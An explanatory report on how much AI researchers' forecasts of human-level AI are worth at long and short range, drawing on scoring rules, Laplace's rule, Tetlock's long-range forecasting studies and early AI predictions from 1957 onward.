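# How much AI researchers' forecasts tell us, decades ahead and one year ahead

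## What it means for a forecast to carry information

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. Some of its questions will be answered soon, such as what score the best system will reach on a given test by December, or how much AI companies will earn next year. The best-known question is when machines will match people at every task, and AI researchers surveyed since 2016 have mostly given dates decades ahead.

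Some prominent people in the field think such distant dates are worth very little. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that people can rarely confidently predict the timing of a big technological development "beyond a one- or two-year horizon". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares the problem to looking into fog. He told an interviewer that one sees clearly for a year or two and "then beyond that you have no idea" (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*). On this view, a reader should assume that an expert who forecasts "2060" has no idea of the date, but should still give some trust to an expert's forecast about next year.

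The view that AI researchers' forecasts carry no information decades ahead but do carry some one year ahead combines two claims, and either could be wrong without the other. Dates forecast decades ahead might carry a little information. Experts might also do well a year ahead for reasons unrelated to their expertise, for instance because anyone could have made the same forecast by extending the trend on a chart. Testing either claim requires defining what counts as information and what to compare the forecasts with.

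### What the dates refer to

A forecast date is only as clear as the event it refers to, and surveys of AI researchers have asked about different events. Recent surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (quoted in Alexander, *Through a Glass Darkly*, 2023). They also ask about the full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than workers. An older survey used HLMI to mean something weaker, namely machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person.

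Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no fixed definition. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society compares with that of the Industrial Revolution, though some authors, including Alexander, use it for AI that can do whatever people can. Because these definitions set different thresholds, two people who forecast 2030 and 2045 may expect the same course of events but be giving dates for different points in it.

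The range of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. In this report, long-range means ten years or more, and short-range means up to about three years.

### Three things "no idea" can mean

Someone who says that experts have no idea when human-level AI will arrive might mean that the experts are very uncertain, that their forecasts add nothing to what anyone could have guessed, or that their forecasts are no use for making decisions. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

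A forecast can be very uncertain and still carry information. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI early. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a better summary than "four years", but adds that it undersells the information in the distribution. It undersells it by quite a lot, because by Ord's reading Kokotajlo put 28% on the current US presidential term alone, which is a bold claim about an event of this size.

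In the second sense, a forecast is near-uninformative when it barely improves on a baseline, meaning a forecast that anyone could make without expertise. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of someone who announces, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will land heads. Over many tosses this person's record will look excellent, but nobody learns anything from the forecasts because everyone already expected 50%. The view under test depends on this second sense. Alexander also had it in mind when he asked whether he could replace his whole article on AI forecasts with the words "WE DON'T KNOW", and tentatively answered no.

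How useful a forecast is for a decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $10. It is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 10%, so a forecast of "somewhere between 15% and 60%" is enough to justify it. Ord's own case is similar. He puts about a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI within five years, and a book takes about five years to have an effect, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. Even an excellent forecast, however, may not help with a decision. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any given policy would change that chance.

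### Scoring a probability

To find out whether forecasts add anything, one has to score them. For questions with a yes-or-no answer the usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, runs from 0 to 2 and is twice as large, which can mislead anyone comparing published figures.)

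The main alternative is the log score:

log score = average of log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

This score is 0 for a perfect forecaster and negative for everyone else, so higher is better. With logarithms in base 2, the difference between two forecasters is measured in bits. A difference of one bit on a question means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did.

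Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces x, the expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x². Its slope with respect to x is 2(x − p), which is zero only at x = p, where the penalty is lowest. A forecaster who exaggerates to look bold or hedges to look careful therefore scores worse on average.

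An invented example shows what the scores measure. Ana, Ben and Dora each forecast the same ten events, of which four happen. Ana knows that events of this kind happen about 40% of the time, so she says 40% for all ten. Ben sorts the events into two groups of five. He says 80% for each event in the first group, of which three happen, and 20% for each event in the second, of which one happens. Dora sorts the events the same way and gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that she says 99% where he says 80%.

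| Forecaster | Brier score | Part due to calibration | Part due to refinement | Log score, bits per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.240 | 0.000 | 0.240 | −0.97 |
| Ben | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.200 | −0.92 |
| Dora | 0.276 | 0.076 | 0.200 | −1.69 |

The two middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends to every proper scoring rule. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The calibration part of the score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Ana's calibration is perfect because she said 40% and 40% happened. Ben gets a small penalty because he said 80% where 60% happened. The refinement part is the penalty that would remain if one corrected every stated probability to the true share. It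 falls as discrimination improves, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ana has no discrimination because she gives every event the same probability.

Ben beats Ana although she is better calibrated, so a good calibration record alone proves little. Dora discriminates as well as Ben but finishes last because she was overconfident. The log score penalizes her much more heavily than the Brier score does. Her two misses at 99% account for 13.3 of the 16.9 bits she loses over the ten questions. Which penalty is fairer depends on the use. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence does less harm.

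The example also shows that it takes many questions to separate forecasters by their scores. Over all ten questions, Ben leads Ana by half a bit, which means he gave the actual sequence of outcomes about 1.4 times the probability Ana did. That difference is too small to conclude much from. With ten more sets of questions like these, we could start to tell them apart.

By the same arithmetic, a wide forecast can carry more information than a narrow one. Suppose a baseline anyone could adopt gives an event an 80% chance of happening in the next 400 years, spread evenly, or 0.2% a year. One forecaster spreads the same 80% over the next 40 years, which puts 2% on each year. If the event comes in year 25, this forecast beats the baseline by 3.3 bits. A second forecaster puts 99% on the next five years and spreads the last 1% over the 95 years after that. If the event comes in year 25, this forecast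 does worse than the baseline by more than 4 bits. It would have beaten the baseline by 6.6 bits had the event come within the five years, so a narrow forecast can be very informative, but only if the forecaster has good grounds for it.

### Three baselines

Everything above depends on which rival forecast is used for comparison. Muehlhauser lists the lack of any baseline among the main reasons why old long-range forecasts are so hard to learn from, because without one, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. For example, "In ten years, world population will be larger than 5 billion" is correct but uninformative.

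The simplest baseline is to predict no change, for example that borders will stay where they are and the party in power will stay in power. This works well for things that seldom change and badly for anything that grows.

Trend extrapolation assumes that past trends will continue. If a test score rose from 40 to 50 last year, the baseline forecast for next year is 60. The method requires a series of past measurements and a choice of trend that is easy to overlook, because a straight line and steady percentage growth give similar forecasts for about a year before they diverge. For short-range questions about AI, where measurements are plentiful, trend extrapolation is usually the baseline a forecast has to beat.

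Neither helps with an event that has never happened. There one can fall back on an ignorance prior, a probability that comes only from how long the event has failed to occur. The usual version is Laplace's rule of succession. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

The rule follows from assuming that the event has some fixed chance of happening each year and that, before looking at the record, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of n years without the event is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m years without it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that, after n years without the event, another m will pass without it, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule.

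If people have tried and failed to do something for 30 years, the rule gives about a 3% chance of success in the next year, 24% in the next ten years, and 50% in the next 31. These figures depend on when one starts counting. If the attempts had begun 70 years ago, the ten-year figure would be 12%. The unit of time also matters when the record is very short. With no record at all, the chance for the coming year is 50% if one counts in years and 92% if one counts in months. People who apply the rule to human-level AI therefore argue mostly about the starting year. The rule is crude, but it is a fair baseline for long-range forecasts because it uses only the record of failure so far. An expert who cannot forecast better than the rule has no idea, in the second sense, when the thing will happen.

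### Better than whom?

An edge is how much better one group's forecasts score than a named rival's. Reports of forecasting success often leave out the rival, which can make a modest result look impressive.

Suppose some measure of AI progress has doubled every year and now stands at 100. The public expects 120 next year, superforecasters expect 150, AI experts expect 180, and the outcome is 210. The experts were more accurate than the public and the superforecasters, but less accurate than the trend, which pointed to 200. Beating the public shows only that experts know something most people don't, which may be just that the trend exists. Beating superforecasters shows that knowledge of AI adds something to general forecasting skill. Experts would have to beat the trend to show that their judgement adds anything to extrapolation.

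*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than both superforecasters and the public, but still expected too little. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) attributes much of the best-known AI forecasters' success to their willingness to take straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously. If that is right, these forecasters did much better than other people but may have done only slightly better than a baseline that extends the trend.

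Several of the best comparisons set AI researchers against superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters are seldom specialists in the subject they are forecasting. Most of the questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, as Muehlhauser notes, ran for one to six months, and most concerned politics and economics. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to other subjects and to forecasts decades ahead, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* counts this as a weakness of every group of forecasters chosen for their track record. AI researchers know the technology, but they can publish good work on one type of algorithm without thinking about the pace of the whole field or practising putting numbers on it. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise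 deserves more weight on AGI.

### Testing a date decades away

The obvious way to evaluate long-range forecasts is to collect many of them, wait, and score them. Muehlhauser complains that each round of this takes at least ten years, and that most forecasts from earlier decades are unfit for scoring. Some were precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But it is unclear what would settle a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities or had reason to think that anyone would check their forecasts.

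Human-level AI will arrive only once, so its arrival will give each forecaster one score. Even ten questions hardly separated Ben from Ana, and this score will come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe. Until then, only indirect checks are possible, and Alexander names three: whether the forecasts agree with one another, how they shift over time, and how well the same people predicted nearer events.

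Agreement, or coherence, is the quickest to test. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should presumably be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2016 survey the median date for full automation of labour came 77 years after the median for HLMI. Much of that gap is probably a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The gap shows that the respondents had no settled belief about the dates, but not which median is closer to the truth. Passing the test would also prove little, because Laplace's rule gives perfectly coherent forecasts without any knowledge of the subject.

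Alexander cites Platt's Law, the joke that forecasts of human-level AI always put it about 30 years away, whatever the year. Such a sliding date can be reasonable. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay describes rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. Under Laplace's rule the date recedes even faster, because each further year without the event moves the even-odds date two years later. But a sliding date does suggest that the forecaster sees no sign of the event coming closer, and in that case the forecast carries information about how rare the event is and very little about when it will come.

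Intermediate predictions offer the most evidence because they can be scored in the ordinary way. The researchers who gave dates for HLMI also predicted when AI would write a passable school essay or fold laundry, and many of those dates have passed. If a group predicts such milestones no better than simple baselines do, it is hard to see why it would do better on HLMI. Success on the milestones is weaker evidence, because Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on sharply defined questions a year ahead but poorly calibrated on vague ones decades ahead.

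## Forecasts made 5 to 25 years ahead in politics and technology

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of political experts for the probabilities of events up to 25 years away. Few people expected them to show any skill at that range, and the questions were a sideline to a much larger study of forecasts one to five years ahead. By 2022 the last of the 25-year forecasts had come due, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). They credit Muehlhauser with prompting them to do this. He had searched for studies of long-range forecasting and found none that both covered a good variety of questions and avoided serious flaws.

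### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants in both years estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen people counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because they had spent much of their career on the subject or had written about it, and nine counted as specialists on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

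Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give the forecasters a sporting chance, so they picked things that change slowly. They also left out countries like Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expects to build a bomb. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Topic | Years ahead | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
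| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The "no change" forecaster gives every event a probability of zero. The base-rate forecaster gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that actually happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline is harder to beat than a base rate estimated at the time.

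On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat it easily at 10 and 25 years, and also beat the generalists. On average, they gave 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the specialists' edge came from better discrimination between countries that would test and those that would not. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea first tested one in 2006.

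Specialists did no better than generalists in forecasting borders, at any range. Both groups' scoring penalties were about a third lower than the base-rate forecaster's for forecasts 5 and 10 years ahead, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the Brier score worsened by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders for each additional year ahead. Some of that is because more borders move in 25 years than in five, which nearly doubles the penalty even for a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. A better measure of how much the forecasters knew is how far they beat the base rate. When the study's log scores are converted into bits, the nuclear specialists beat it by nearly 0.3 bits per question at both 10 and 25 years. The border specialists beat it by about 0.15 bits at 5 and 10 years and 0.03 bits at 25.

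By this measure, the border forecasts were almost uninformative 25 years ahead, while the nuclear forecasts were nearly as informative at 25 years as at ten. The border figure probably makes those forecasts look slightly worse than they were. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and had to round very low probabilities down to zero, which they did so often that 65% of all answers were zeros. Tetlock and colleagues treated each zero as 1% when calculating the log score, which gives a penalty of 6.6 bits whenever an event forecast at 1% happens.

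The nuclear result rests on only three countries that acquired the bomb, two of them in the same year. The significance tests also treat 126 scores as separate observations, although they come from 42 questions that each appear three times, once per range. But the specialists' edge over the generalists survived changes to the outcomes. It grew slightly when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired the bomb, and shrank but did not disappear when they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and might have done better with more time. Tetlock and colleagues still attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

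Another reservation is that neither baseline uses any information about individual countries. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a handful of questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence, would reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts. If so, the specialists might have forecast little or no better than a generalist with a good checklist. But the generalists had no such checklist, and knowing which questions belong on one is a kind of expertise.

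### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock's larger study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is famous for a much bleaker result, based on about 28,000 expert predictions. According to a summary in Cato Unbound, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin.

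When Muehlhauser looked up the scores in the book, he found that expert accuracy declined less over longer horizons than he had assumed. People often cite the book for the claim that it falls to chance about five years out. Tetlock's discrimination score can be read roughly as the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted. For experts, it was about 16% on short-term questions (one or two years ahead) and about 13% on long-term questions (mostly three to five years ahead). For people forecasting outside their field, it was about 14% and 13%.

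Both groups therefore still knew something at three to five years, but the experts' already small advantage over the non-experts disappeared. The experts' calibration also got slightly worse at the longer range, while the non-experts' improved. For anybody deciding whether to ask a specialist, the loss of that advantage is more relevant than the failure people usually cite.

The two studies can be reconciled by looking at the questions they asked. Many questions in *Expert Political Judgment* were about matters such as economic growth or which party would hold power. Simple rules based on the recent past can forecast some of these well, and hardly anything helps with the others. The nuclear questions were unusual because the useful facts were fairly stable and specialists knew them better than other people did. Tetlock had once written that nobody could predict anything in politics or economics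 ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" (quoted by Muehlhauser). The specialists beat the generalists even when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that went nuclear, which is hard to explain if Pakistan and North Korea were as obvious to everybody as a sceptic might claim.

Tetlock's later work showed that some people forecast much better than others. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteer forecasters won every year. They put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reported that these people stayed accurate for two more years and across hundreds of questions. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should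 have slipped back towards the average.

Superforecasters were also better at forecasting further ahead. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports that shows how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly at longer ranges. That is possible, but similar accuracy at 125 and 375 days is weak evidence about accuracy 25 years ahead.

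In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) studied the gains from training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting the best. More than half of the gain came from reducing noise, the random variation in how people turn a hunch into a number. Averaging many people's forecasts also removes noise, but it can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

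The 25-year study gives weak evidence that noise makes up more of the disagreement between forecasters at long range. Tetlock and colleagues compared a plain average of the forecasts with a more elaborate method, which works best when different forecasters know different things. With enough forecasters, the elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years, but the plain average did slightly better at 25. One explanation they offer is that differences in specialized knowledge still lead to different forecasts 5 or 10 years ahead, while most of the disagreement about year 25 is noise.

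### Technology forecasts graded in hindsight

Political forecasts may be a poor guide to technology forecasts, because technological progress depends more on physics and engineering than on what a few leaders decide. Some technology forecasts seem to have held up well over decades. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) graded forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems and electronic warfare. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put it at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

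A Brier score requires a probability and a clear outcome, but a grader working in hindsight often has only a sentence to compare with what happened. If the sentence is vague, the grader has to decide what it meant while already knowing the outcome. Suppose a forecast has three reasonable readings, each with an independent 40% chance of coming true. A grader who accepts any of them will mark the forecast correct 78% of the time, while a forecaster who had committed to one reading would have been right only 40% of the time.

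One vague 1964 forecast that Muehlhauser lists said automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. A grader who accepts chess would mark the forecast correct, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but one who requires general intelligence would mark it wrong.

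Strict grading rules can go wrong too. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that treated each of more than 400 old long-range forecasts as a prediction of when something would first happen. Somebody forecast in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The study also credited some forecasts with perfect timing when they hadn't predicted when anything would happen, such as a forecast that a population would grow at a certain rate. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the results.

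Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study was the model for the commissioned one, concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser does not find their version of a random guess convincing. How often random guesses are right depends on the range of dates they are drawn from. Suppose an invention arrives in year 20, and graders accept any date within six years of that. Someone who picks dates at random from the next 40 years will be right 30% of the time, while someone who picks from the next 100 years will be right 12% of the time. Forecasters who are right 20% of the time do worse than the first guesser but better than the second.

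The 76% and "worse than random" results come from different forecasts, and each depends heavily on the graders' choices, so we can't conclude that the truth lies somewhere between them. The military figure probably does reflect some real foresight, but long development times can explain part of it. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that a major defence programme commonly takes about two decades to get from a concept to a working capability, after ten or more years of basic science. Someone writing in 1995 could therefore have seen much of the equipment of 2020 in laboratories and planning documents. They would largely have known what people wanted to build, but would still have had to guess which projects would succeed.

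### Why AI is a harder case

Readers of Muehlhauser's essay objected to asking whether long-range forecasting works in general. One replied that the answer is trivially yes in some cases and trivially no in others. The useful question is which of the cases above AI resembles.

AI does not much resemble the topic where experts did best. That topic involved military development that takes a long time, while AI companies release new models every few months. Tetlock and colleagues accepted only topics where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so a forecaster could get a decent score by expecting most things to stay as they were. AI changes much faster and at an uneven pace, and Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster where the rate of change is unstable.

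The forecasters also had different tasks. The nuclear specialists succeeded by telling which countries were likely to get the bomb. Anyone who gave Pakistan a 90% chance and Sweden zero would have scored well over 25 years, whether Pakistan tested its bomb in 1998 or in 2012. HLMI is a single event, and forecasters have to predict when it will arrive, so skill at ranking candidates helps little.

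A question about nuclear war is closer to the HLMI question, because it also concerns a single event with little or no track record to learn from. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same people how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. On average the nuclear specialists gave it 5% over ten years and the generalists gave it 13%. Nobody has used one in combat since, so the specialists have the better score so far. If somebody had done so in the first ten years, the generalists would have had the better average Brier score over the two resolved ranges, 0.73 against 0.85. The two groups gave almost the same answers over the longer ranges, 29% and 30% at 50 years and 40% and 42% at 100 years. Whatever the specialists knew that made them more optimistic about the next decade made almost no difference to their forecasts for the next half-century.

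The averaging result is also relevant to surveys of AI researchers, which report the median of hundreds or thousands of answers. A large sample removes most of the noise, so the median can be steady even if no respondent knows much about the date.

Tetlock and colleagues offer one way to judge long-range forecasters before their forecasts come due, which is to check whether specialists beat generalists at shorter ranges. As the range grew, accuracy fell slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists had that edge, and quickly on borders, where they had none. Two topics are weak evidence for a rule, and the pattern may not carry over to AI, since superforecasters did very well on political questions but have a weaker record on AI. But if it holds, AI researchers who can't beat well-informed outsiders on questions a few years away are unlikely to beat them on questions decades away.

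## Early predictions of human-level AI, 1957 to 2013

AI researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, so the dates in many of their oldest long-range forecasts have already passed. The best-known forecasts were wrong by decades, and people often cite them to show that AI experts always expect too much too soon. But those forecasts came from a handful of enthusiasts, and many of their colleagues were more cautious.

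### The pioneers

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The published version of the speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years.

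In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a line often quoted from a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources and found that this one sounds bolder out of context. Simon expected people to keep many jobs in 1980, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. He was therefore probably not predicting HLMI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, but his claim about what machines could do was still badly wrong.

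Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". It was still unsolved in the 1990s. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the most extreme prediction attributed to him, but he may never have made it. He denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the Moon for months.

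The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in revising his date in public. In 1962 he guessed that machines would overtake human intelligence in 1978. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. His date had become 16 years later in eight years, and Laplace's rule moves the even-odds date by the same amount after eight more years without success. The match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it from someone who had learned only that the event had not happened yet.

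Other prominent scientists were sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. Neither gave a date, so a collection of dated predictions could not include them. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers did not discuss the pace of progress.

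### The 1972 survey

The earliest known survey on the question suggests that many researchers shared the sceptics' doubts. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Respondents estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level", apparently choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50.

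The people who said 20 years or less were wrong. Those who said 50 years were predicting 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. No system at the time matched an adult in every area, and whether one does now depends on what "adult human level" means, which Michie did not define. If today's systems qualify, the 50-year group missed by only a few years. The largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years, but predicted nothing more specific.

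Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer of 50 years was longer than the medians in almost all later surveys, which were mostly 30 to 40 years. The coarse answer options may exaggerate the difference, since people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If the 50-year answers stood for dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years ahead, the median would be about 42 years ahead, in 2014.

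We can also compare the survey with Laplace's rule, an ignorance prior. If we count from 1947, when Turing wrote the paper that Michie treated as the start of the field, the rule would have given a 43% chance of human-level AI by 1992 and 66% by 2022. The researchers gave 27% and 58%, if we treat the shares of respondents as probabilities. The comparison is rough because nobody asked them how confident they were. Since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, their forecast scored about 0.3 bits better than the rule. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI got its name, would increase their advantage to 0.7 bits, while counting from 1936 would remove it.

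The researchers did about as well as the rule or slightly better, on a single outcome. This is far from proof of insight, but it counts against the idea that early AI researchers as a group were absurdly optimistic. The date of the survey matters, though, because Muehlhauser found that most researchers had begun to realize how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. A poll in 1960 might have produced answers closer to Simon's.

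### Did experts and laypeople give the same dates?

Forty years after Michie's poll, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, asked whether experts and non-experts predicted different dates for human-level AI. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI from literature going back to 1950, and 95 of them said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

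The experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, made in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no indication that experts predicted any better than non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala thought this was to be expected from research on expertise. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and predicting the arrival of human-level AI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. They rejected one popular explanation for bad forecasts, that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected date of death.

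The popularity of dates about 20 years away resembles Platt's Law, the claim that forecasters put human-level AI about 30 years away whatever the year. Alexander explains that 30 years is a convenient answer for a forecaster who has no idea. It is far enough away that nobody will ask which current research could get there in time, but close enough to interest the audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. The data support only a loose version of the law, since two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range. The surveys since 2016 are a better test because similar groups of researchers answered the same questions several times.

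### The mistake in the data

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for the basis of each prediction and counted the entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

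Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time sorting people by field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from Grace's forecasting project, describes a more thorough revision. It dropped duplicates, survey summaries, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, which left 65. The first two columns of figures below come from Armstrong's new comparison and the last two from the revised data:

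| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |

The groups now look quite different, although six people are too few to show what laypeople thought. The correction removes the evidence that experts and laypeople gave the same dates, but it does not show that the experts knew more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, which could explain why AGI researchers gave early dates. The medians of the two groups with the most technical knowledge were also 18 years apart.

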